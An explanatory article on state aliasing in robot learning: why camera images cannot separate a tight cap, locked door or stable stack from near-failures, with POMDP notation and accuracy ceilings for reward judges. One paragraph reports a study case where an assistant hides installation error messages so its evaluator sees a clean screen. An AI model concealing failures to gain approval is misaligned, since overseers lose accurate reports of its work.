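# State aliasing in physical tasks: outcomes that passive sensors cannot tell apart

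## What does it mean for two outcomes of a physical task to look the same?

State aliasing is a problem in robot perception and robot learning in which two physical situations that differ in some way that matters produce the same sensor readings, or readings too similar to help much in telling them apart. The problem is worst when one situation is a success and the other a failure. A bottle cap that needs another fraction of a turn can look just like a tight one, but it leaks when someone tips the bottle over. A door that is shut but not locked can look the same as a locked one because the latch is out of sight. A tower of identical-looking blocks with the heaviest on top looks like one with the heaviest at the bottom, but it topples more easily when bumped.

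Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022), in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, group these three cases because one convenient way of teaching robots fails on all of them. In this method, which they call "exemplar rewards", a person photographs some finished outcomes, and the robot practises until its own results resemble these success images. If a picture of a tight cap could also show a loose one, the training gives the robot no incentive to finish the turn.

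### States, observations and rewards

When a robot arm closes a bottle under a camera, the *state* is everything about the bottle and the robot that affects what happens next. This includes the positions of the cap and the gripper, as well as how hard the cap presses on its seal, which no camera registers. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver, at one moment or over a period of time. Here it is an image, perhaps together with the angles of the robot's joints. An *observation function* gives the probability of each possible observation for each state. It can describe a noisy camera, where one state yields many slightly different images, as well as cases where many states yield the same image.

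A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, usually a trained neural network. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over time. Nobody has to show the robot how to close a bottle, but the reward is then the only specification of what counts as a closed bottle. Engineers can write the reward by hand or train a *reward model*, a function that scores an attempt from observations.

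Together these parts make up a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took the framework from operations research and set it out for artificial intelligence as six items, $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. For the bottle they would be:

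- $S$, the states: every combination of cap angle, pressure on the seal, gripper position and so on.
- $A$, the actions: the movements the arm can make, such as gripping, twisting and letting go.
- $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A twist usually tightens the cap, but sometimes the gripper slips.
- $R(s, a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, for instance 1 for letting go of a tight cap and 0 for anything else.
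- $\Omega$, the possible observations: all the images the camera could deliver.
- $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain the hidden quantities. If it left out the pressure on the seal, two bottles in the "same" state would behave differently when somebody tips them. Roboticists still often work with the simpler version, in which the robot sees the whole state. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2019) use the simpler version in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, but acknowledge in a footnote that the POMDP describes most robot learning problems more accurately. They explain that its use was uncommon because POMDPs are hard to solve.

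### Success and near-failure

The *success condition* is the property of the state that makes the task done. Some success conditions are much easier to check with a camera than others, even when the tasks use the same object. The robot benchmark *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) includes unscrewing a bottle cap, and counts an attempt as complete only if the thread has fully disengaged and the robot has lifted the cap to a specified distance. This leaves a gap between cap and bottle that shows in an image. Tightening succeeds when the cap is tight enough not to leak, but no visible separation marks that point. The benchmark also doesn't count rotation of the cap as success, only as a sign that the gripper is transmitting the needed torque. Rotation would be an even weaker sign in tightening, because a cap can turn a long way and still not be tight enough.

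A *near-failure* is an outcome that misses the success condition but resembles success, such as the slightly loose cap. If a judge passes it, the result is a *false success*. State aliasing, as it concerns outcomes, is the case where a success and a near-failure produce the same or nearly the same observation. In the notation above, with "look" for an action that leaves the cap alone, the strict version says that

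$$O(\text{tight}, \text{look}, o) = O(\text{loose}, \text{look}, o) \quad \text{for every image } o.$$

Whether two outcomes alias depends on the sensors as well as the bottle. Two caps may look the same in an image taken from above the table but be easy to tell apart in one taken at the level of the thread. Aliasing is harmless when the difference doesn't matter, as when two tight caps press on their seals with slightly different force.

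Images that are nearly identical can still contain evidence that distinguishes the two outcomes. If a loose cap casts a thin shadow that a tight one does not, a judge who passes the loose cap has misread the image. If the images are strictly identical, a more careful judge would do no better with the same image. The wrong verdict is the same in both cases, so the verdict alone does not show whether the judge misread the evidence or had none.

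### Looking and tugging

*Passive observation* means reading sensors without acting on the object to get evidence. Watching the bottle, listening to it, and moving a camera around it are all passive. A *physical test* is an action on the object, such as a tug or a push, chosen because its result depends on the hidden state. For example, a gentle twist in the opening direction turns the cap if it is loose but not if it is tight, so the images taken afterwards differ.

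*Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016), a survey of robots that learn about objects by handling them, separates actions that exert a force on the environment from actions that only adjust the sensor. In one of its examples, a robot must work out how two Lego blocks on a table are joined. Looking at the motionless blocks from more viewpoints does not help. The robot finds out by pulling on the upper block hard enough to detach it.

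Some cases are hard to classify as passive or active sensing. In another of Bohg and colleagues' illustrations, a robot has to estimate the weight of a sphere and watches a person push it. The robot sees motion that a still scene would not have shown, but it does not know how hard the person pushed, so a light sphere pushed gently and a heavy one pushed firmly remain hard to tell apart. Pushing the sphere itself with a known force would remove that ambiguity. Watching someone else's push is still passive observation, though of a much more informative event. Readings that the robot records while tightening a cap are also passive, even though its gripper touches the cap throughout, because it applies the force to do the job and any evidence is a by-product.

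The older robotics term "active perception" can cause confusion here. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016), by Ruzena Bajcsy and colleagues, defines an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wishes to sense, and then chooses what to perceive, and how, when and where. That definition can include tugging on an object. In practice, Bohg and colleagues point out, most work under this name is about vision and moving or adjusting a camera. Circling a bottle with a camera to find the best view is therefore active perception, but it is still passive observation because nothing has pulled on the cap.

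Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the POMDP framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A robot that tugs on a door learns something about the lock and may also open the door. The distinction is still worth keeping for outcomes that depend on hidden properties. Kroemer and colleagues hold that a robot trying to alter a hidden property will need to interact with the world to verify that it succeeded, for example by pulling on a door to make sure that it is locked. They note that passive perception can sometimes approximate such a property, but that interaction often gives a more accurate estimate.

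### Hidden from the policy, or hidden from the reward

So far "the robot" has meant anything that looks at the bottle. But training involves both a policy, which needs information to choose actions, and a reward, which needs information to score outcomes. The hidden state can cause problems for either one.

Much of the current work on aliasing concerns the policy. *IntentVLA* (2026) includes a set of test tasks in which a robot moves a phone from one stand to another. While the phone is in mid-air, the camera image no longer shows which stand it came from and which one it should go to. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) collects similar situations, such as scenes that look alike even though the robot has repeated a movement a different number of times. In these cases the missing fact was available earlier, so memory can supply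 it.

Kaelbling and colleagues show how memory can help distinguish states that look the same, using a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. A step east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The robot starts on one of the three plain squares, each equally likely. It keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state, and updates it after every action and observation. After one step east without seeing the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such step they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably on the fourth square, even though that square looks the same as the first two.

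Memory could also help a policy with the simulated door that Huang and colleagues built. The latch is behind the door and turns with a four-armed handle on the front. Because the four arms are identical, one view of the handle fits four positions of the latch, a quarter turn apart. But the robot might see the latch before it closes the door, and a policy with memory could then track the latch by following the handle.

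A reward model trained on success images cannot learn from history, because a photograph of a locked door does not record the turns that locked it. Training on recordings of whole attempts would at least supply that history. Engineers can also compute the reward from better sensors than the policy has. Huang and colleagues mention a thermal camera that measures the level of a liquid during training, while the policy learns to pour using ordinary colour images. But engineers have to fit such equipment separately for each task.

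A reward based on the true state also does not make up for a policy's inability to observe that state. When Huang and colleagues rewarded a policy according to the true position of the latch, it locked the door in 71 percent of attempts. Given the time of ten retries, it succeeded in only 60 percent, because it tended to turn the latch too far. It succeeded in 98 percent when a check of the true state stopped it at the right moment. The reward was correct, but the policy had no way to detect during the attempt that it had finished.

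In the reverse arrangement, the policy sees the full state but the judge does not. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this arrangement for software assistants that learn from people's choices between pairs of attempts. In one example, an assistant installs a program and can hide the error messages, so the person sees a clean screen and has to guess whether the installation failed. Training then maximises the person's estimate of how well things went, given what was on the screen. Giving the assistant more memory or sharper sensors would not help, because it can already detect that the installation failed.

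### Where the term comes from

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem around 1990, focusing on how it affects the policy. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called it "perceptual aliasing", a phrase they had already used in a conference paper, *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robot moved coloured blocks and received only 20 bits of input, mostly about the two places it was attending to. Two arrangements of blocks could therefore produce the same 20 bits. The bits could also change when the robot shifted its attention, even if no block had moved.

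Whitehead and Ballard illustrated the problem with a chain of eight states with the goal at the right-hand end, where the best policy is always to move right. Suppose the third and sixth states look the same to the robot. It learns a single value for both, somewhere between their true values, which makes the third state seem closer to the goal than it is. When the robot is just past the third state, it therefore estimates that turning back is better than moving on. Whitehead and Ballard found that a learner that started with the best policy would move away from it. They also distinguished "overt" actions, which change the world, from "perceptual" actions, which change only what the sensors attend to, and their remedy used perceptual actions to tell the confused states apart.

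In all of this work, the reward was a function of the true state of the world, so there was never any doubt about whether the robot had reached the goal. The same is true of the definition in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, which covers situations that look alike but call for different responses. For example, a robot that sees only forward must decide whether to back up, and the answer depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. Huang and colleagues (2022) applied "state aliasing" to the outcomes of tasks, where a success is confused with a near-failure and the confusion affects the reward. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) uses the phrase differently, to mean that a network merges distinct states in its internal representation, and finds that this can happen even when the input shows the state in full.

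## What is hidden in a bottle cap, a lock and a stack of blocks?

A tight bottle cap differs from a slightly loose one mainly in how hard it presses on the rim of the bottle. That force closes the path liquid would leak through, and it depends on how far somebody turned the cap, how long ago they stopped and what the seal is made of. None of these changes the outside of the bottle much.

### The cap

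A bottle's screw thread is a ramp wound around its neck. Many caps have a *liner* under the top, a disc of plastic foam or coated paper pulp. Once the liner meets the rim, turning the cap further squeezes the liner, which pushes back. In the packaging thesis *Model for Predicting Application Torque and Removal Torque*, Pisuchpen (2000) compares the liner to a spring that holds the cap's thread against the bottle's. The resulting *clamping force* (packaging engineers say "sealing force") seals the bottle. *Torque* is the twisting effort that produces this force.

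Suppose that the cap moves down 3 mm in a full turn, a distance known as the *pitch* of the thread, and that a robot stops 15 degrees short. The cap then sits higher than it should by

$$\Delta h = \frac{15}{360} \times 3\ \text{mm} = 0.125\ \text{mm}.$$

If the seal acts as a spring with a stiffness of 400 N/mm, the clamping force is lower by

$$\Delta F = 400\ \text{N/mm} \times 0.125\ \text{mm} = 50\ \text{N},$$

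roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes. In an image where a scene 20 cm wide fills 1,000 pixels, 0.125 mm is about 0.6 of a pixel. The missing turn is hard to see too, because the ribs around the edge of a typical cap look much the same after a small rotation. A logo on top would show the rotation, but not the angle at which this particular cap becomes tight. The liner also makes up for unevenness in the rim and the cap, so a tight cap needn't sit at exactly the same height on every bottle.

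The pitch in this example is realistic. BSI's *Glass packaging* (2014), a European standard for returnable glass bottles, gives 3.175 mm for a 28 mm neck. The plastic bottles in Pisuchpen's thesis had a coarser thread. Some water bottles have three threads side by side, so the cap drops three pitches per turn. The drop per turn is called the *lead*. A standard from the German standards body DIN (2011) lists one such neck with a lead of 6.35 mm, and a companion standard (DIN, 2011) gives a lead of 9 mm.

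| Neck | Drop per full turn | Height left by stopping 15° short |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3 mm | 0.125 mm |
| 28 mm returnable glass (BSI) | 3.175 mm | 0.13 mm |
| 28 mm plastic, single thread (Pisuchpen) | 4.24 mm | 0.18 mm |
| 26.7 mm water bottle, three threads (DIN) | 6.35 mm | 0.26 mm |
| 26.7 mm water bottle, three threads (DIN) | 9 mm | 0.38 mm |

So the example is at the low end, and a good close-up might catch the last case.

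The stiffness is a guess, and to check it one needs to know how much force a real cap exerts. Pisuchpen derived this from the torque $T$ by balancing the forces on the cap:

$$T = F\left(r_t\,\frac{p\cos\theta + 2\pi\mu_t r_t}{2\pi r_t\cos\theta - \mu_t p} + \mu_s r_s\right)$$

Here $F$ is the clamping force, $p$ the pitch, $\theta$ the angle at which the two threads touch, $r_t$ and $r_s$ the average radii of the thread contact and the seal, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_s$ the coefficients of friction there. The first term is the torque taken up by the thread, and the second is the torque that drags the liner around the rim. For a 28 mm cap, Pisuchpen applied 14 inch-pounds (1.6 N·m). This agrees with a rule of thumb in O.Berk's *Packaging Crash Course*, a supplier's guide, that the torque in inch-pounds is half the cap's diameter in millimetres. With the friction that Pisuchpen measured, this torque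 gives a clamping force of about 130 N for a foam liner and about 280 N for a pulp liner, which slides more easily.

Losing 50 N would therefore reduce the foam-lined cap's clamping force by more than a third. At 400 N/mm, 130 N compresses the liner by 0.33 mm, which is believable for foam about 1 mm thick. The cap drops that far in roughly the last 40 degrees of the turn, so the whole clamping force builds up over that angle.

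These figures also show why torque is a poor measure of clamping force. Without friction, producing 130 N would take only about a twentieth of the torque; the rest goes into overcoming friction. Two caps that look identical from outside and were tightened with the same torque can press on the seal with forces that differ by a factor of two, depending on the liner.

Measuring the force directly was difficult enough that Pisuchpen wrote a second thesis about it, *Measuring and Modeling the Effect of Time and Temperature on Removal Torque* (2002), using a cap with a strain gauge, a foil strip whose electrical resistance changes as it stretches. At 14 inch-pounds of torque, the first sample reached 110 pounds of force (about 490 N). The device was designed to avoid rubbing at the liner, so this is more force than an ordinary cap would reach. It is also too much for the 400 N/mm spring to explain,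 because a 1 mm liner would have to shrink by 1.2 mm. The seal must be stiffer at such forces, and stopping 15 degrees short would reduce the force by more than 50 N.

Fifteen minutes later, at room temperature, the force was down to 61.8 pounds (about 275 N). A second sample went from 107.1 to 58.3 pounds. Both caps lost about 45 percent of their clamping force although neither had moved, because plastic under constant compression gradually pushes back less, a process called *stress relaxation*. This matters more for state aliasing than the pixel count does, because even a perfect measurement of the cap's height and angle would not reveal the loss.

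The torque needed to open the cap was also misleading. When Pisuchpen put that torque into the equations, the estimated force was 62 percent too high for one sample and 75 percent too high for the other. A cap can also become harder to open while its seal weakens. In one study the dissertation describes, the opening torque rose for about ten days, apparently because the liner was sticking to the rim.

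A loose cap can't be detected by watching for it to unwind, either, because it stays where the robot left it, whether or not it is tight enough. A thread is *self-locking* if friction alone keeps it from turning back under load, and Pisuchpen derives the condition $\mu_t > \cos\theta\tan\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the slope of the thread. One of the 28 mm caps needed a friction coefficient of at least 0.047, and the measured values averaged between 0.16 and 0.20. A loose cap can later leak, or rattle and fall off in transit, according to O.Berk's guide.

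Some caps, such as Amcor's *28mm CompactGuard® PCO-1881* for fizzy drinks, seal inside the bore of the neck instead of squeezing a liner against the rim. For caps with a plug that fits into the neck, PlasticsToday (1998) advises designers to concentrate the contact near the tip of the plug. The spring calculation doesn't carry over directly to these caps, because their seal depends on how hard the plug presses sideways. The contact is inside the bottle, so a view from outside is even less likely to reveal it.

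### The door

An ordinary hinged door can be "closed" in three ways. If it is only *shut*, it sits in its frame and a pull opens it. If it is *latched*, a spring-loaded bolt has slid into a hole in the frame, and somebody has to turn the handle first. If it is *locked*, turning the handle doesn't free the door, either because a second bolt holds it or because the lock has disconnected the handle.

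These states differ in how far a bolt reaches into the frame and whether the handle can pull it back. The bolt is a few centimetres long, but the gap it crosses is only a few millimetres wide, so the door and frame hide nearly all of it. A latch stuck in the retracted position leaves the door flush with the frame, just as a working latch does.

On many doors, the handle's position doesn't show whether the door is shut, latched or locked. A spring returns a lever handle to horizontal as soon as someone lets go, so its position shows only that nobody is holding it. A handle without a return spring stays where someone leaves it, so its angle could be informative, unless the handle is symmetrical.

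The simulated door of Huang and colleagues, whose handle has four identical arms, is a case of this second kind. To imitate perfect vision, the simulation gave the robot the exact angle of the door, the position of the frame and the pose of its own hand. The robot lacked only the identity of each handle arm, which better vision could not have revealed, so it received the handle's angle as a number between 0 and 90 degrees.

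Some locks do show their state. Designers often connect the hidden bolt on a public toilet door to a visible disc that turns from green to red when the bolt slides shut. A camera can detect the disc's colour, but the result is only as reliable as the connection between the disc and the bolt.

### The stack

The third case has no hidden moving part. Take three cubes, 5 cm on each side, that look the same but weigh 1, 1 and 4 units, and stack them in line. What decides how easily the tower falls is the height of its centre of mass, the average height of its parts weighted by how heavy they are. The centres of the cubes are 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 cm above the table. With the heavy cube at the bottom, the centre of mass is at

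$$h = \frac{4 \times 2.5 + 1 \times 7.5 + 1 \times 12.5}{6} = 5\ \text{cm},$$

and with the heavy cube on top it is at

$$h = \frac{1 \times 2.5 + 1 \times 7.5 + 4 \times 12.5}{6} = 10\ \text{cm}.$$

Now tilt the table slowly. The tower goes over when its centre of mass passes beyond the lower edge of the base, which is 2.5 cm from the middle. The angle at which this happens is

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{2.5}{h},$$

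or 26.6 degrees for the first tower and 14.0 degrees for the second. Putting the heavy cube in the middle gives 18.4 degrees. The calculation assumes that the cubes don't slide first, which takes a coefficient of friction of at least 0.5 for the most stable tower. A photograph of the three towers would be the same photograph.

A tower that cannot stand falls over by itself, and a camera can record the fall, so a picture of a standing tower proves that it can stand undisturbed. The picture does not show the tower's *margin*, meaning how much disturbance it could take. If the task is "build a tower that stands", success images are enough. If the task is "build a tower that survives a tilt of 20 degrees", the tower with the heavy cube at the bottom succeeds, and the other two are near-failures that look exactly like it.

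The margin also depends on the kind of disturbance. If the cubes are glued together, a slow sideways push at the top edge starts to tilt the tower when it reaches a sixth of the tower's weight. This threshold is the same wherever the heavy cube is, because the weight always acts 2.5 cm from the pivot edge and the push acts 15 cm up. But the bottom-heavy tower can lean further before it goes over. To topple it, a bump has to supply enough energy to raise its centre of mass by 0.59 cm, compared with 0.31 cm for the top-heavy tower. So a push just strong enough to start the tilt wouldn't distinguish the two towers, but a bump of the right size could knock over only the top-heavy one.

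Huang and colleagues built a version of this problem in simulation, with one block much heavier than the other two. The robot's readings gave the exact position of each block but did not identify which block was which, and the robot learned a block's weight only by picking it up.

### What an object would do

Philosophers call a property a *disposition* if it consists in how a thing would respond in certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. "Tight", "locked" and "stable" are dispositions too. A tight cap wouldn't leak if the bottle fell over in a bag, a locked door wouldn't open if someone pulled it, and a stable tower wouldn't fall if someone bumped the table. A picture shows the shapes and positions of surfaces, usually at a moment when the bottle is upright and nobody is pulling the door or bumping the table.

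Each disposition has a physical basis that exists when the photograph is taken. For the lock, that basis is the position of the bolt, which an X-ray could in principle find. For the cap, position is only part of the basis, because the same height and angle can occur with a force of 490 N or 275 N. For the stack, what matters is which of the three identically shaped blocks is heavy, and their positions don't reveal this. The obstacle to a visual judgement is therefore different in each case, although all three pictures look like success.

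A success condition therefore needs to state what the cap has to withstand, because "tight" alone is incomplete. A cap that is good enough for a bottle of water standing on a shelf may fail when the bottle lies on its side in a hot lorry. Pisuchpen found that tropical heat and humidity had a significant effect on relaxation. The same physical state can be a success for one purpose and a near-failure for another, and the camera image is the same in both cases.

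Other tasks have the same structure. Huang and colleagues mention a screw, a table leg and, less obviously, a smoothie of the right consistency. Consistency is a disposition too, since it concerns how the drink would flow if someone poured it.

Snap-fits are parts that click together, such as pen caps, battery covers, snap-on lids and the lenses in a pair of glasses. Kumar, S and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* that a flexible part bends and stores energy as someone pushes. When the push reaches a critical load, which depends on the shape and the material, the part snaps past an edge and settles into its locked position. A lid may move only a fraction of a millimetre between just before the snap and just after it, but an unsnapped lid comes off when someone lifts the box by it. A robot can register the brief jolt of the snap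 as it happens, but a photograph of the finished box doesn't record it.

Kumar and colleagues put plugs such as USB-C and Ethernet in the same family. A half-seated Ethernet plug is a particularly deceptive near-failure because its pins may already make contact, so the network works until someone moves the cable and the plug falls out. Checking that the device functions therefore wouldn't show whether the robot had fully inserted the plug.

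The flat ribbon cables inside electronic devices are harder still to judge by eye. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion*, worked with a cable whose socket allowed 0.5 mm of play. Camera-based alignment typically leaves an error of up to 1.5 mm. Other components often block the view, and the parts are so small that a misalignment may not show at the camera's resolution. Ling and colleagues warn that a system may register a failed insertion as a success, in a setting where failed insertions are expensive.

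By contrast, a camera with a clear view can check whether a drawer has been pulled out by 20 cm, because success depends only on the drawer's position. The image might be too dark, or the judge might misread it, but no hidden fact about springs, bolts or weights could turn this success into a failure. The same is true of opening a refrigerator, which Huang and colleagues give as an example of a task that success images can specify. Closing the refrigerator is harder to check from an image, because a door that rests against its seal can look closed and still swing open when someone bumps it.

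## When can no judge, however good, tell success from near-failure?

If a tight cap and a loose cap produce the same images, and each image appears equally often for both, no judge using those images can tell the caps apart. A *judge* here is anything that turns an observation into a verdict, such as a person looking at a photograph, a reward model, or a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text and responds in text). If the two sets of images only partly overlap, a judge can do better than guessing, but only up to a limit.

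### Identical images

Write $g(o)$ for the probability that a judge passes the cap as tight on seeing observation $o$. For a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same image, $g(o)$ is 0 or 1. For one that sometimes guesses, it lies in between. The chances of passing a tight cap and a loose cap are then

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{tight}) = \sum_o g(o)\, O(\text{tight}, \text{look}, o),$$

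$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{loose}) = \sum_o g(o)\, O(\text{loose}, \text{look}, o).$$

Under strict aliasing, $O(\text{tight}, \text{look}, o)$ equals $O(\text{loose}, \text{look}, o)$ for every image $o$. The two sums therefore agree term by term, so the judge passes loose caps exactly as often as tight ones.

Using a larger network, training it more, or letting it reason longer about the picture only produces a different $g$. The same is true of sharpening the image first, or describing it in words and judging the description. None of these changes helps, because the proof makes no assumption about how $g$ was produced. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for models that predict illness from medical records. It shows that no processing of the recorded variables can raise the best achievable accuracy above what those variables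 allow.

Extra training data showing other bottles, even a million photographs, can only change $g$. But a photograph of this particular bottle, taken yesterday after somebody had checked that it didn't leak, may well help, because it is a further observation of the same object.

An observation that cannot confirm success can sometimes still rule it out. In the simulated door of Huang and colleagues, each handle reading fits four latch positions. If the latch holds the door only near one position, a reading 45 degrees away from it fits no position that locks the door, so the attempt must have failed. A reading that fits a locked door doesn't confirm success, because it also fits three positions that leave the door unlocked.

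Even a very strict reward can credit a failure. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) propose rewarding the robot only when its observation exactly matches the goal observation. They argue that this reward never credits a failure, because identical observations imply identical states. This assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one state, which is reasonable for one of their tasks, pushing a rope into a given shape under a camera. The assumption fails for the cap, so the robot can be rewarded for a loose cap whose image exactly matches that of a tight one.

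### Overlapping images

Strict aliasing is an idealisation for most real objects. The two states usually look somewhat different, but the same image can come from either. Suppose a thin shadow under the rim appears in 30 percent of images of loose caps and 10 percent of images of tight ones. The shadow is then weak evidence of a loose cap.

The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how far apart two such distributions are. For any collection of images, such as all those with a shadow, we can compare how often each kind of cap produces an image in it. TV is the largest difference over all such collections. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if no image could come from both. If the shadow is the only clue, TV is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

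Turning this into a ceiling on accuracy requires a way to measure accuracy. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right. A judge that passes everything scores 0.50, and so does one that flips a coin.

Now let $A$ be the collection of images that a judge calls tight. A tight cap produces an image in $A$ with probability $P_t(A)$, and a loose cap does so with probability $P_l(A)$. The judge's balanced accuracy is

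$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_t(A) + 1 - P_l(A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_t(A) - P_l(A)\big].$$

By definition, the last bracket cannot exceed TV. The ceiling is therefore

$$\text{BA}_{\max} = \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}.$$

The best judge puts into $A$ every image that tight caps produce more often than loose ones. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a judge that picks among several rules at random scores the average of their scores. With the shadow as the only clue, no judge can score above 0.60.

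Chowdhury and colleagues give the same derivation, but the result is much older. Reiser, Schlötterer and Granitzer (2019), in *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings*, trace the link between TV and the best achievable accuracy to a 1951 paper by Blackwell. (They let the distance run from 0 to 2, so their formula has a quarter where this one has a half.)

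The ceiling depends on which outcomes the judge must assess as well as on the camera. If a robot fails by leaving caps on the table, the ceiling is close to 1. If the robot improves until its only failures are caps that are almost tight, the ceiling falls, even though the camera is the same.

A larger difference in reward isn't always easier to see. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to pick which of two scenes deserves the higher reward. It was right more than 80 percent of the time when the rewards differed moderately, but its accuracy dropped for the largest differences. They attribute the drop to scenes that look alike but have very different rewards, such as those just before and just after an object slips out of the gripper.

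### A cap with a mark on it

Suppose every cap has a mark painted on its edge, and a camera measures the mark's angle. A loose cap stops 15 degrees short of tight, as in the earlier calculation. The final angle also varies from bottle to bottle with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, perhaps because the threads start in different places. The camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that both sources of variation are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent. It also defines tightness by angle alone, so it ignores the gradual loss of clamping force, which the angle would not show.

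Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the measured angle has a spread of

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} \approx 20.6 \text{ degrees}.$$

With two Gaussians of equal spread, the best rule is to draw the line halfway between the averages, here 7.5 degrees from each. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a Gaussian that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The ceiling is then

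$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{7.5}{20.6}\right) = \Phi(0.364) = 0.642.$$

The best possible judge is right 64.2 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

Even a camera with no noise would raise the ceiling only to $\Phi(7.5/20) = 0.646$, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing where the mark on this particular bottle should end up.

Suppose instead that the judge knows each bottle's own tight position to within 2 degrees (again a standard deviation), perhaps because the person who painted the mark had first tightened the cap with a torque wrench and noted the angle. The judge can subtract that angle from the measured one. What remains is a spread of $\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.4$ degrees, and the ceiling becomes

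$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{7.5}{5.4}\right) = 0.918.$$

The original camera and the original image now allow 91.8 percent. The only thing that has changed is a note about the bottle.

Taking more pictures of the motionless cap is less useful than it sounds. Averaging $m$ frames divides the variance of the camera noise by $m$, so the spread becomes

$$\sqrt{20^2 + \frac{5^2}{m}}.$$

Averaging several frames doesn't reduce the 20 degrees of uncertainty about the bottle's tight position, because every frame shows the same bottle. Four frames raise the ceiling only from 64.2 to 64.5 percent, and a million frames would not raise it past 64.6. If the tight position is known, camera noise causes most of the remaining uncertainty, and four frames raise the ceiling from 91.8 to 99.0 percent. These gains assume that the noise differs from frame to frame. Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same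 in every frame, such as one caused by a fixed reflection.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the general formula for patients who answer the same questionnaire several times. The gain levels off at a limit set by the variation between people. They have not tested this prediction on patients.

Measuring a new feature helps a judge more than measuring the same one again. Suppose a second feature of the cap has a ceiling of 64.2 percent by itself and varies between bottles independently of the mark. Using both raises the ceiling to 69.7 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated ceilings for real data of this kind, where the task was to predict whether an adult's long-term blood sugar was in the diabetic range. The estimated ceiling on balanced accuracy was 0.711 with questionnaire answers alone, 0.715 with body and laboratory measurements alone, and 0.762 with both.

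### Why two outcomes look alike

The two caps may look the same in several situations, which call for different remedies. In all the cases below, the angle is the only clue to tightness.

| Situation | Ceiling | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| No mark, and 24 identical ribs, seen from above | 50% | Nothing, with this view of this cap |
| Mark visible and tight position known to within 2°, but the camera adds 30° of noise | 59.8% | Averaging 100 frames: 98.1% |
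| Mark on the side facing away from the camera, tight position unknown | 50% | A camera on the other side: 64.2% |
| Mark visible, tight position unknown | 64.2% | Knowing the tight position to within 2°: 91.8% |

The ribbed cap is exactly aliased because its 24 evenly spaced ribs look the same after every 15-degree turn. With the noisy camera, the difference is in the data but smaller than the noise, so longer observation or better equipment will recover it. The hidden mark can't be seen from the camera's position. When the mark is visible but the tight position is unknown, the camera is adequate, but the judge doesn't know where the mark should end up on that particular object.

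*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes an example of the viewpoint problem. A robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Most of the evaluators credited the attempt when they had the front view and withheld credit when they had only the wrist view. Withholding credit is a sensible response to missing evidence, but it is the wrong verdict here because the attempt succeeded. An evaluator that withholds credit whenever it cannot see into the drawer will also give a real failure the same verdict as this success.

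Krack and colleagues gave their reward model two camera views to reduce occlusion and ambiguity. Data from sources other than cameras can also help. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) examines simulated false successes and asks how much of the evidence of failure is in proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints, and how much requires vision.

### Does it help to know that the robot usually succeeds?

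People rarely judge a bottle from the image alone. They may also know how often the robot succeeds, which can make their average accuracy much better than a coin flip. If the robot tightens 95 caps out of 100 properly, a judge that calls every cap tight will be correct 95 percent of the time, even under exact aliasing.

But it will also pass every loose cap. Background knowledge of this kind, called a *prior*, is the same for every bottle the robot closes, so it can't single out the loose ones. Under exact aliasing, looking at the image leaves the probability that the cap is tight at 95 percent, which is a good estimate but is the same for the five caps that leak.

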